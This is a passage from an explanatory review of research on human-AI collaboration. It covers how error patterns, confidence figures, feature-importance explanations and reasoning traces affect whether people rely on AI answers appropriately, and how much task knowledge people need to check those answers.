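| Errors outside the pattern | Errors inside the pattern | Earnings from accepting outside | Earnings from accepting inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 4 cents | −16 cents |
| 0% | 85% | 4 cents | −13 cents |
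| 0% | 70% | 4 cents | −10 cents |
| 15% | 85% | 1 cent | −13 cents |

In every row, the best policy is to accept outside the pattern and compute inside it. The share of players who made the best choice rose over time in the first three conditions. In the last condition, where errors occurred on both sides of the boundary, the share stayed close to 50%.

This supports the idea that randomness makes an AI's failures harder to learn, but the last result could also be due to the payoffs. A player who correctly accepted an answer outside the pattern gained only 1 cent on average and sometimes lost 16, so there was little reward for learning the pattern instead of always pressing the button. The samples were also small, with 25 workers in each condition before the researchers removed the worst-performing quarter to exclude careless participants. That may also have removed people who tried and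 failed to learn, making the task look easier than it was.

Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers consider giving up a little accuracy for errors that people can predict. In the earlier example, the trade could be worthwhile even if it lowered the AI's accuracy by 10 percentage points. A person who is right 70% of the time alone can reach 92.5% with an AI that is right 80% of the time and makes all its errors in one recognisable quarter of cases, but only 90% with an AI that is right 90% of the time and fails at random. However, predictable errors matter much less if the person can check every answer with little effort.

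### Errors on easy and hard tasks

People may expect an AI to fail on the tasks they find hard themselves. If so, errors on easy tasks should surprise them more and might discourage them more from using the AI. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* with 577 American adults and an AI tool that drew diagrams from written instructions.

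Each participant first watched the tool try to draw ten diagrams of increasing or decreasing complexity. It failed on one, three or five of them, an error rate of 10%, 30% or 50%. The failures were on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others. Participants then saw new diagrams and bid for the chance to have the tool draw each one from their own instructions. They earned 50 cents for each success. The computer picked a random price, and participants paid it and used the tool only if their bid was at least that high. With this procedure, people do best by bidding what they think the chance is worth.

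The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Participants bid an average of 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.161).

The result is evidence against a large effect of task difficulty on bids, since the experiment had enough participants to have a good chance of detecting a difference of about 5 cents. It doesn't show that error patterns are irrelevant, because both groups saw errors that followed an equally noticeable pattern and no group saw random errors. Anthis and colleagues propose adding random or less noticeable errors in a later experiment, and expect these to reduce reliance more than errors on easy tasks do. A calculator illustrates their reasoning. Its abilities are very unlike a person's, but people readily rely on it because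 they know what it can do.

Bids may also be only a rough measure of what participants expected. If participants had bid as though the tool would succeed as often for them as it had in the demonstration, the averages would have been 45, 35 and 25 cents. The actual bids fell by 6 cents instead of 20, perhaps because participants also doubted their own instructions. On a questionnaire about how useful they expected AI to be, errors on easy diagrams did lower the scores more than errors on hard ones (p = 0.036).

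The comparison also averaged bids across all the new diagrams, so it does not show whether participants had learned to bid less on the kind of diagram the tool had got wrong, which they would need to do to benefit from the pattern. Because participants bid before the tool drew anything, the experiment did not test whether they could catch a bad diagram by comparing it with the sketch.

Few other experiments are comparable to this one. The abstract of *Navigating AI Errors*, a July 2026 paper on human-AI teams, notes that little earlier research compared different patterns of AI error.

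### Telling people where an AI fails

Developers who know where an AI fails could tell its users directly. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, call such statements behaviour descriptions. These describe how the AI performs on a group of cases, for example "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance", whereas the usual explanations describe why it gave an answer. Cabrera et al. argue that behaviour descriptions are useful because developers often cannot fix a known failure without causing new ones.

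They recruited 225 people to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone, some had a simulated AI, and some had the same AI along with descriptions of how it behaved. Each person judged 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary cases, two of the five in one problem group and one of the five in the other. Across the three tasks, the problem groups included very short reviews and two similar species of woodpecker.

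On reviews and birds, people with the AI and the descriptions were significantly more accurate than people working alone. This was not true on satellite images, where people working alone were already about 90% accurate. The person and AI together did better than either alone only on birds. In all three tasks, people who had the descriptions did not have significantly higher overall accuracy than people who used the AI without them, so the experiment does not establish how much the descriptions added.

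The descriptions had the clearest effect on the woodpeckers, where people with only the AI's answers did worse than people working alone, and the descriptions removed that harm. On the problem reviews, the descriptions made no significant difference. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants did not know whether to override an answer even when they knew it was probably wrong. Because a review could only be genuine or fake, participants could have raised the AI's score from 22 to 26 out of 30 by reversing its answers in both problem groups, but they evidently did not use the warnings this way.

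The descriptions also seemed to encourage people to accept the AI's answers when there was no warning, and those answers were usually right. This helps only if the list of known failures is reasonably complete.

Finding those failures is a problem in itself. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) presents a method that looks for groups of cases where people misjudge the AI, describes each group in plain language and teaches users whether to use or ignore the AI there. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues note in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) that this training improved people's accuracy on an image task but not on exam questions they answered with help from the language model GPT-3.5.

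To find out why, Stringham and colleagues used two measures of how useful a failure pattern is. Coverage is the share of the AI's errors that fall within the pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers within the pattern divided by the number of right ones. In the earlier example, the quarter of cases containing all the errors has a coverage of 100% and an error ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4. If the errors were random, any quarter of the cases would have a coverage of about 25% and an error ratio of about 0.25.

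They applied these measures to 4,900 school mathematics problems, grouped by the skill each one tests, and looked for groups with an error ratio of at least 0.5. They found five such groups for GPT-3.5, which together contained 37.6% of its errors, and only one for the more accurate GPT-4o, which contained 11.2%. A user who memorised these patterns would still have had no warning of most errors. The remaining errors may also follow patterns, because other ways of grouping the problems might reveal them, and a more accurate model has fewer groups that can reach a fixed error ratio.

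Automatic methods also recovered these known patterns imperfectly. On a scale from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match), descriptions from the 2023 method averaged at most 3.25. A simpler method, giving a language model the wrong answers and asking what they had in common, scored as high as 4.47 in one test.

Stringham and colleagues then taught failure patterns from the 2023 study to 20 people, and asked them before and after the training whether they would use the AI for each question in a set. Eighteen became better at predicting when it would fail. But there was no untrained comparison group, and participants saw the same questions both times, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Some applied the lessons to the wrong cases. Their accuracy at predicting failures rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but fell from 50% to 8% on questions about machine learning.

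The 2023 study also used a different measure, which was whether people answered more questions correctly. Someone may learn that an AI is unreliable on a subject and still have no better answer to give. Stringham and colleagues leave open how to help users in that position.

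## Explanations that describe how the model reached its answer

A feature-importance explanation, unlike a warning about an AI's known failures, describes how the model reached a single answer.

Suppose a lender's model gives every applicant 50 points, adds 4 for each year in their current job and 10 if they own their home, and subtracts 15 for each missed payment. It predicts repayment if the score is 60 or more. An applicant who has spent six years in the job, owns a home and has missed one payment scores 50 + 24 + 10 − 15 = 69, so the model predicts that they will repay. The explanation is a short list:

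- years in current job: +24
- home ownership: +10
- missed payments: −15

This list is completely faithful to the model. It also shows that without the home, the score would have been 59, which would have changed the answer. But anyone with the applicant's file and a copy of the model could produce the list without knowing whether any borrower had ever repaid a loan. The list would still show +10 for home ownership even if owning a home had nothing to do with repayment.

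Most modern models are not simple sums, so explanation methods have to approximate them. LIME, a widely used method, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple sum that approximates the model's output for similar cases. For text, designers usually highlight the most influential words.

### What such an explanation can add

Chen and colleagues turned the point about the lender's list into a theorem. According to their Theorem 2, once a person has seen the model's answer to a case, an explanation computed from the model g alone cannot tell them anything more about the true rule f or the model's error z for that case unless they bring knowledge of the task. The argument has five premises:

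- **The explanation comes only from the model.** For a given case X and model g, the explanation E is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. In symbols, P(Y, Z | X, g, E) = P(Y, Z | X, g), where Y is the correct answer and Z is the value of z for that case.
- **The person has already seen the answer.** If the answer were hidden, the explanation could help the person guess it, which is Chen and colleagues' Theorem 1. Once the answer is visible, there is nothing left to guess.
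- **The stated answer is the best the model can give.** The explanation therefore cannot contain a better one.
- **The person makes full use of any information they have.** The theorem describes the most that a person could learn and ignores effort, time and mistakes.
- **The person has no knowledge of the task.** They may have general abilities, such as telling colours apart, but they do not know, for example, where the prostate appears on a scan.

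A person who satisfies the last premise can do no better than accept every answer. Chen and colleagues conclude that complementary performance is impossible in this case. At the other extreme, a person who already knows the correct answer can find any error by comparing it with the model's answer, without needing an explanation.

Their example is an alien who sorts news articles by topic without understanding any human language. The model labels an article "sports" and highlights the word "basketball". The alien can learn that the model associates this string of symbols with sports, but not whether articles containing it are about sports or whether the model has made a mistake this time. If the model is right about 90% of articles, the alien will be right about 90% of them with or without the highlights. This difficulty differs from the one with loans because an article's text settles its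 topic, whereas a loan file leaves the outcome open. A human reader could check the article's label in seconds.

People who know about the task can use a description of how the model reached its answer to judge whether the answer is right. Chen and colleagues distinguish judgments about relevance, or whether the model used information that bears on the question, from judgments about mechanism, or whether it used that information in the right way. For example, a judge who expects education to lower a defendant's risk may suspect an error if the model treated it as a sign of higher risk.

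Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, proved a similar result for the opposite kind of reader, one who knows exactly how every combination of features relates to the outcome. Let R(V) be the average payoff from choosing the best action given information V, and let Ŷ be the model's prediction. Then:

R(X, Ŷ, E) = R(X, Ŷ)

The explanation doesn't help this ideal reader because it is computed from X and Ŷ, which the reader already has. If the reader can see all the model's inputs, the same reasoning gives R(X, Ŷ) = R(X), so the prediction doesn't help either. AI predictions often do help people, so real people are not like this ideal reader.

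Given both results, an explanation could still help someone who knows something about the task but cannot work out everything the case implies.

### When the premises fail

An ideal reader who processes information without effort would learn nothing from being shown the route through a maze, because the route follows from the layout. But it saves real people the work of searching for it. A highlight in a long document can also save them searching if it leads them to the passage that determines the answer.

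Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of imperfect reader who might benefit. One perceives the features only imprecisely and may find the explanation easier to use than the full case. The other has sound beliefs but does not reliably choose the best action. This reader can estimate whether the AI is right by checking how well the highlighted features match their own sense of what matters. Unlike the alien, both readers already know something about how the features relate to the outcome.

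Saving effort also has a risk, because someone who relies on highlights to skim a review can miss an unhighlighted sentence that reverses the verdict. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues described below, 27% of the participants who mentioned using highlights on beer reviews said the highlights helped them read faster, as did 32% of those who mentioned using them on book reviews.

The premise that the model states its best answer can also fail. Suppose a language model correctly calculates that a bill comes to $84 but then gives the answer as $48. Even the alien could see that the two numbers differ and suspect a mistake. The repeated-question experiments by Hägele and colleagues also suggest that the premise can fail, because a model whose error falls when its answers are averaged can do better than any one of those answers.

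A model that gives its best answer can also have useful information about how likely that answer is to be wrong. Suppose an AI is 95% sure of half its answers and 65% sure of the others, and is right at those rates. A person who is right 70% of the time on both halves would get 80% right by accepting every answer. If they see the AI's confidence and override the less certain half, they get 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 82.5%. The AI's answers are the same, but the person knows more about z. Chen and colleagues allow f, g and z to be read as probabilities. On that reading, the confidence is part of the prediction and the theorem holds, but it fails if the person sees only the answer and then receives the confidence as an explanation.

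This works only if the confidence figures are accurate, which usually requires information from outside the model. Bansal's team found that their model's raw confidence scores were unreliable and corrected them using cases with known answers. Chen and colleagues recommend including such information in explanations. For example, a detector of fake hotel reviews could highlight the word "Chicago" and add that the model is right 90% of the time when that word is important. That figure comes from comparing g with f, so the theorem does not apply to it.

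### Plausible reasons for wrong answers

Fok and Weld give two reasons why people with some knowledge of a task still gain little from descriptions of the model's reasoning. The AI may have a plausible reason for a wrong answer, so the explanation doesn't reveal the error. It may also have a bad reason for a right answer, and seeing that reason may lead the person to reject the answer.

The damage depends on how much more often bad reasons accompany wrong answers than right ones. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 are right, and that its explanation looks plausible for 90% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones:

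| Explanation | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 720 | 140 |
| Implausible | 80 | 60 |

A person who rejects every answer with an implausible explanation still accepts 140 of the 200 wrong answers. They also reject 140 answers, 80 of which were right. If they then solve the rejected cases themselves with 70% accuracy, the person and the AI together get 720 + 98 = 818 right, slightly more than the AI's 800. If their accuracy is only 50%, the total is 790, and the person would have done better to accept everything. Fok and Weld add that the person saves no time on the rejected cases, because they have to solve them from scratch.

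A gross flaw is a stronger signal. In Fok and Weld's example, an AI diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a mark outside the lung. A doctor knows that such a mark cannot be evidence of a tumour, and so has good reason to distrust the diagnosis. But the patient may have cancer anyway, so the doctor still has to read the scan. Such flaws also have to be common to make much difference. If 20 of the 1,000 explanations above contained a gross flaw and 18 of those answers were wrong, a person would be right to distrust all 20, but 182 other wrong answers would remain.

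Fok and Weld acknowledge that, in a few experiments, people working with an AI did better than either people or the AI alone when explanations exposed serious enough errors. They argue this is unusual because models more often fail for reasons that look sensible.

### Highlights compared with confidence

Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations add anything to a simple confidence figure. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks. In two of them, participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative, with 50 beer reviews in one task and 50 book reviews in the other. In the third, they answered 20 logic questions from preparation material for the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Participants earned extra for high scores, and on the reviews they could not score high enough by copying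 the AI.

About 100 people completed each version of each task. Some worked alone, and some saw the AI's answer with its confidence. The rest also saw one of these explanations:

- **One-sided:** the words or arguments supporting the AI's answer.
- **Two-sided:** support for the AI's answer and for the next most likely one.
- **Adaptive:** one-sided when the AI was confident and two-sided when it was not.

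For reviews, LIME chose the words to highlight. The researchers also tested an adaptive version in which a member of their team chose the phrases. No automatic method produced reasonable explanations for the LSAT, so the researchers wrote short arguments based on a preparation book, including arguments for wrong options.

On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time working alone and 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence. Adding one-sided highlights gave 88%, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.24). The highlights also made no significant difference on book reviews (p = 0.22) or the LSAT (p = 0.64). Two-sided explanations did not differ significantly from one-sided ones on any task, and the adaptive version did not beat confidence alone. The human-chosen phrases did not significantly improve accuracy either, although participants were more likely to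 call them useful.

The overall figures combine opposite effects. On beer reviews and the LSAT, one-sided explanations helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong. On book reviews, these explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. The researchers suggest that most people could already see the AI's mistakes on book reviews and learned to rely on it less. In a sample of written comments, 30% of participants judging book reviews said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% on the LSAT.

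Unlike the alien, these participants could all read the reviews, so the result suggests that knowledge of the task is not enough to make highlights useful. The LSAT result addresses a different question, because people wrote those arguments instead of computing them from the model. It shows that a well-written argument for a wrong answer can mislead people even when it does not describe any model's reasoning. The experiment does not show whether explanations would help people who see no confidence figure.

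Guo and colleagues later reanalysed the review data and estimated that most of the explanations contained almost nothing useful beyond what people's own judgments already captured. They also reanalysed an earlier experiment on fake hotel reviews by Lai and Tan, where explanations did help. Highlighted words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting words at random raised it by 7, and the margins of error overlapped. Random highlights contain no information about the model's reasons, so much of the gain may have come from something else. Highlights of any kind may have made people follow the AI more, which would have helped because it was right 87% of the time and people alone were right only 51%.

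*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separated the effect of an AI's prediction from that of its explanation by showing participants the prediction first and the explanation afterward. Participants became more accurate after seeing the prediction. The explanation did not improve their accuracy further (p = 0.96), but it raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 (p = 0.01).

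### Whether an explanation has to be faithful

Fok and Weld argue that explanations that describe the model more accurately would not help much with a single decision. The weights of a large linear model are a perfectly faithful explanation, but nobody could use thousands of them to check an answer. An unfaithful explanation can still help people check an answer. They cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's view that people often reach an answer by fast intuition and then justify it by slower reasoning. If the justification is sound, it supports the answer even though it does not describe how the person found it.

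Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people learn what an AI can do over time, and that an unfaithful one can feel deceptive. Guo and colleagues agree that faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful explanation, but they also reject verifiability as the test. They point out that a statement of the model's accuracy, the same for every case, can improve decisions by prompting people to use their own knowledge. A loan officer who learns that the model is often wrong may give more weight to a phone call about a lost job.

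This is a good objection to the claim that explanations help only by allowing verification, since the officer has not checked the model's answer. But it concerns how much to rely on the AI in general, and does not let the officer tell which of two similar answers is wrong. Guo and colleagues also did not measure verifiability in their reanalysis.

Whether faithfulness matters for a single decision depends on how the person uses the explanation. The doctor who distrusts a diagnosis because the explanation highlights a mark outside the lung is judging the model. If the highlighting method is inaccurate and the model never used the mark, the mark is no reason to doubt the diagnosis. Someone who checks the steps of a calculation is judging the calculation, so it does not matter whether the model followed those steps. Chen and colleagues treat faithfulness as a premise for combining explanations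 with human knowledge, but say that faithfulness to the model's decision boundary (g) alone is not enough to improve understanding of the task's true decision boundary (f) or the model's errors (z).

### Displayed reasoning

Many language models now write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. This text, called a reasoning trace, often contains steps that a reader can check, though it may not describe the computation that produced the answer.

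Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, asked 50 people to find errors in six formats of reasoning generated by the language model GPT-5. The problems involved arithmetic, logic and factual questions. The researchers started with correct solutions and planted exactly one error in some of them, either a miscalculation or a false premise. The table gives the results for four of the formats:

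| Format | Found the faulty step | Reported an error in correct reasoning | Chose it as their favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Subproblems solved in order | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| A plan, then its execution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| A general template, then its application | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

The planted errors were not part of the model's reasoning, so the altered text did not faithfully record it. People could still find the faulty steps, which supports Fok and Weld's view that an explanation need not be faithful to help people check an answer. The most popular format was one of the worst for finding errors, so people's preferences would have been a poor guide to which format helped them most.

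The exact percentages are less certain. Each person judged each format only once in this part of the study, so each pair of error rates comes from at most 50 judgments. Participants also saw all six formats for the same problem, some correct and some not, and could have found an error by comparing them, which a user with a single explanation cannot do. Even after finding a faulty step, a user still has to judge the answer, which can be right despite the mistake.

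Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested harder problems, which participants were not expected to be able to solve. They gave high-school graduates eight mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from an Indian engineering entrance examination. The AI's answer was right on four and wrong on four, and participants earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly. There were 25 people in each group:

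| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

In one study, showing people reasoning traces along with the answer raised their acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left their acceptance of wrong answers almost unchanged. The gap between the two acceptance rates was as large with traces as with arguments for and against the answer. Palod and colleagues, who ran the study, conclude that traces persuade people without informing them and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their results do not support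 so sharp a contrast. Each rate is based on about 100 judgments, with a margin of error of roughly 10 points, so the study cannot establish which kind of explanation is best.

Even with a trace, people accepted more than half of the wrong answers. They were also bad at telling when a trace had helped them. When participants said a trace helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and were right about whether it was correct 56% of the time. When they said the trace did not help, they accepted the answer 36% of the time and were right 67% of the time. This is consistent with traces giving plausible reasons for wrong answers, although the traces people found unhelpful may have come from questions where errors were easier to suspect.

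Raw traces also take effort to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated traces from the model DeepSeek R1 as harder to understand and more mentally demanding than summaries, explanations written afterwards, or correct reasoning generated by an algorithm.

The evidence an explanation cites may matter more than how much reasoning it shows. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with an AI, found that explanations citing specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching between the person's answer and the AI's by 12%. Readers can check such an explanation against the question if they know enough to judge whether the evidence supports the answer.

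## What the person must already know

A doctor must know where the lung is to notice that a diagnosis rests on a mark outside it. Checking an explanation always takes some knowledge of this kind. Psychologists who study how groups solve problems have described how much is needed.

### When one person can convince a group

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin and his colleagues studied how groups agree on an answer when only some members have solved the problem. They called a solution demonstrable if a member who has it can show the others that it is correct. As Fok and Weld recount, this requires shared rules, enough information, listeners who can recognise a correct solution, and a member able and willing to demonstrate it.

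Laughlin arranged tasks on a continuum by how far they meet these conditions. Intellective tasks, such as algebra problems, are at one end and have a demonstrably correct answer. Judgmental tasks, such as choosing the winner of an art prize, are at the other end, and the group succeeds by reaching agreement. Fok and Weld class loan decisions and predictions of reoffending as judgmental. But unlike the art prize, these tasks have a correct answer. For example, the borrower will eventually repay or default. Nobody can demonstrate the answer in advance because the available information does not determine it.

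In 1986 Laughlin and Alan Ellis found that a group working on an intellective task needed only one member with the right answer, provided that the solution was demonstrable. The less demonstrable the solution, the more correct members a group needs. If five people each have an independent 30% chance of solving a problem, and one correct member is enough, the group succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The probability falls to 47% if the group needs two correct members, and to 16% if it needs a majority of three.

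With one person and one AI, the pair fails only when both are wrong, so the same rule gives a + (1 − a)h, the formula for Avery and Blake.

These results show that groups adopt correct answers, but they don't necessarily show why. Aramovich and Larson (2013) point out in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups* that few studies have observed the discussions directly, so it is unclear how often correct members demonstrate their solutions. A group might also follow a member who merely seems sure, and an AI can sound sure when it is wrong.

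Recognising a mistake can be easier than recognising the truth. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (1991), Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead compared groups of four with four people working separately on problems where they had to infer a rule from examples. The groups did as well as the second-best individual at finding correct rules, and as well as the best at avoiding rules that the evidence contradicted. For example, someone given the sequence 2, 4, 8 can reject "add 2 each time" by pointing to the 8, but can't show whether the rule is "double each time" or "add 2, then 4, then 6".

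### Solving a problem and recognising a solution

People can often recognise a correct solution without being able to find one. In a well-known puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. The cannibals may not outnumber the missionaries on either bank, unless no missionaries are there. The shortest solution takes 11 crossings, and many people fail to find it. But anyone who can count can check a proposed solution by comparing the numbers on each bank after every crossing.

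The person does have to know the rules. A plan that begins by sending one missionary across alone is wrong, because it leaves two missionaries outnumbered by three cannibals. Someone who thinks the rule applies only inside the boat would accept it. Fok and Weld describe the minimum as enough knowledge of the task to say what counts as a solution.

In other tasks, recognising a correct answer takes almost as much knowledge as producing one. A person who cannot read chest scans gains little from an AI's outline around a suspected tumour, because they cannot tell a tumour from a harmless shadow.

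### Judging relevance and mechanism

A feature-importance explanation describes only the model, so the reader has to know how the features relate to the right answer. Chen and colleagues distinguish two judgments the reader can make, one about relevance and one about mechanism. A lending model that adds points for a surname early in the alphabet fails on relevance. A model that adds points for missed payments fails on mechanism, because it uses relevant information in the wrong direction.

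Both judgments depend on the reader's beliefs being true. The detector of fake hotel reviews mentioned earlier treated the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake. This worked because paid workers had written the fake reviews about Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay are less likely to mention details such as the street or neighbourhood. Most readers would call the word irrelevant, and if they trusted that first impression, they would have rejected correct answers. If they worked out the reason instead, they could have used it on later reviews, which Chen and colleagues call expanding human intuitions.

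### Taking people's knowledge away

Chen and colleagues tested how such knowledge affects reliance by preventing some participants from using it. They recruited 242 American adults to judge whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Each profile gave only an age and a level of education, along with a prediction and a highlight on the feature that had supposedly mattered more. The researchers invented the predictions and highlights. For 106 participants, they also replaced the feature names with "feature A" and "feature B".

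Each participant judged eight profiles of people who were either in their twenties with master's degrees or in their late forties and had left education after middle school. Participants who could not see what the features meant agreed with the AI 70.64% of the time, compared with 54.32% for those who could (p < 0.001).

Of the 136 people who saw the real names, 70 held the two beliefs the researchers had expected: that education matters more than age, and that income rises with both. Their agreement depended mainly on the prediction. The table describes the profiles of young people with master's degrees, but each rate also includes the mirror-image profiles of older people with little education:

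| AI's prediction | Highlighted feature | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Above $50,000 | Education | 90.71% |
| Above $50,000 | Age | 83.57% |
| Below $50,000 | Age | 25.00% |
| Below $50,000 | Education | 22.14% |

Only the first two rows isolate the effect of the explanation, because the prediction is the same in both. When the stated reason seemed wrong, people became slightly less willing to accept an answer they already found likely (a drop of 7 percentage points, p = 0.017). The much larger drop in the other rows could have occurred even if nobody had looked at the highlights.

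The experiment measured agreement, not accuracy, so it does not show that knowledge helped anyone catch a mistake. The gap between the two groups depends on the choice of predictions, half of which contradicted common sense. If all the predictions had matched common sense, the people who could see the feature names would probably have agreed more often than the others. The result does show that people who know nothing about a task mostly defer to the AI, though those in the experiment still rejected 29% of its answers with no basis for choosing which ones.

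### How people use what they know

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance* (2023), Chen, Liao and colleagues asked 26 people to think aloud as they made decisions with an AI. Half used census profiles to judge whether people earned more than $50,000, and half guessed people's professions from online biographies. Each participant judged 16 cases alone and then again with the AI, which was right on 10 of them.

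For half the cases, the explanation showed how much each feature or word had contributed. For the other half, it showed the two most similar cases from the AI's training data, with both the AI's prediction and the true answer for each.

Participants overrode the AI for three kinds of reason:

- **They had a strong view of the answer.** One participant knew that some truck drivers earn a lot and decided to ignore a low prediction.
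- **They disagreed with the explanation.** Another noticed that the AI had picked out "university" in a biography but missed "adjunct", and concluded that the person was not mainly a professor.
- **They saw signs that the AI was unreliable.** The clearest sign was that it had got the similar cases wrong.

People who had no strong view looked harder at the explanation but usually accepted the answer if they found nothing wrong. Contribution scores also seemed to weaken views people had formed on their own. One participant complained that highlighted words made them "think less".

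| Task | Person alone | AI alone | With contribution scores | With similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 62.5% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 62.5% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

Similar cases therefore produced complementary performance on both tasks. Copying the true answer from the most similar case would not have achieved this, since it would have made participants right only 63% of the time on income and 60% on professions. Some participants learned facts they could apply, including one who switched from "psychologist" to "teacher" after learning from an example that an organisation named in the biography was connected with teaching.

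The published counts suggest that much of the benefit came from seeing the AI's past mistakes. Participants judged 78 wrong answers with the help of similar cases. When the AI had been wrong on both similar cases, participants gave the right answer in 20 of 23 judgments, compared with 14 of the other 55. The AI was never wrong on both similar cases when its current answer was right, so two past mistakes were an unusually reliable sign of another. Contribution scores don't provide this information because they don't compare the AI's predictions with the truth. The similar cases also gave people something to apply their own knowledge to.

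The researchers call their statistics exploratory and urge caution because each task had only 13 participants. Most participants also had experience with machine learning. Some of their reasons for doubting the AI, such as its bias or its trouble with rare cases, might not occur to people without that experience.

### Experts and novices at trivia

If knowledge makes explanations usable, experts should get more from them than novices. In *What can AI do for me?*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) tested both groups on Quizbowl, a trivia game that reveals each question word by word, with the hardest clues first. Players can interrupt to answer. A right answer earns ten points and a wrong one loses five, so players have to judge when they know enough.

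The AI could show a list of guesses with scores, highlights on important words in the question, and passages from similar past questions or Wikipedia. The researchers randomly switched each of these on or off. They analysed 1,983 answers from 30 trivia enthusiasts and 600 from 30 people recruited through a site for paid online tasks.

Highlights improved the experts' accuracy most, while passages improved the novices' most. Only the experts gained extra from seeing the two together. With help, novices interrupted about as early as experts but were less accurate. Feng and Boyd-Graber conclude that novices trusted the AI too much, whereas experts could "mentally tune out bad suggestions".

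One question described an essay whose author had refused to pay a poll tax because of the Mexican-American War. The AI showed a passage saying Thoreau had done this. The three experts who saw the passage correctly answered *Civil Disobedience* before half the question had appeared, while no expert without it did so until 72% had appeared. But expertise did not always help people recognise a right answer. On another question, the AI correctly suggested Copernicus and showed a passage saying the preface to his book "was not actually by him". Three experts rejected the suggestion, although the passage supported it.

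The comparison has two weaknesses. The experts played against one another while the novices played alone. Switching off all the help also hid the AI's answer, so the results do not separate the value of the explanations from the value of the answer.

A later experiment fixed the second problem by always showing the AI's best guess. In *Learning to Explain Selectively*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2022) trained a program to choose which explanations to show each player for each question. They scored players by how likely their answers were to beat an opponent, so a correct answer halfway through a question earned 0.3 points and one at the end earned 0.05.

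Twenty paid online workers and twenty experts took part. Without explanations, the workers scored far below the AI playing alone. With selected explanations, they roughly matched it, which they could also have done by always following its advice. Experts with selected explanations scored higher than the AI alone, so they were adding something of their own. However, the experiment split each group of twenty among several conditions, and no experts played without explanations, so it cannot show how much explanations helped the experts beyond seeing the AI's guess.

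### When professional experience does not help

Experience in a field differs from skill at a particular task. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for example by praising the student's effort instead of just saying "good job". All participants first completed a short lesson on effective praise. The language model GPT-4 supplied advice, and the researchers chose cases so that its advice was right 80% of the time.

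Without AI, the tutors were right 69.6% of the time and the others 71.4%, which was not a significant difference. With the AI's answer but no explanation, the two groups relied on it differently:

| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors | 79.4% | 66.0% | 70.3% |
| Others | 86.6% | 75.5% | 74.2% |

The paper describes this as a paradox of expertise, in which experts lose accuracy by overriding good advice. But the tutors were no better at this task than the other group. They accepted fewer right answers and fewer wrong ones, and the gap between their two acceptance rates was about the same, at 13 points compared with 11 for the other group. Because the AI was usually right, their general scepticism lost them more correct answers than it gained. The groups also differed in average age (22 and 39), so occupation may not explain the difference.

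Written explanations made both groups more willing to accept the AI's answers. Tutors' acceptance rose from 66% to 75% for wrong answers and from 79% to 84% for right ones. Neither written explanations nor highlights significantly improved accuracy, and no group reached the AI's own 80%. Tutors took about 10 seconds per case with a written explanation, compared with 6 without one.

Scepticism can be more useful when experienced people have a way to act on it. Chen, Liao and colleagues cite a study by Cheng and Chouldechova in which less experienced child welfare workers followed an algorithm's risk scores more closely than senior workers, who tended to investigate further.

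### When expertise makes an explanation redundant

An explanation can fail to help because the reader knows too little to use it or enough to do without it. Chen and colleagues call tasks where people already know enough "emulation tasks", because the AI is trained to reproduce judgments that people make reliably, such as recognising the topic of an article. They call tasks where people lack this knowledge "discovery tasks".

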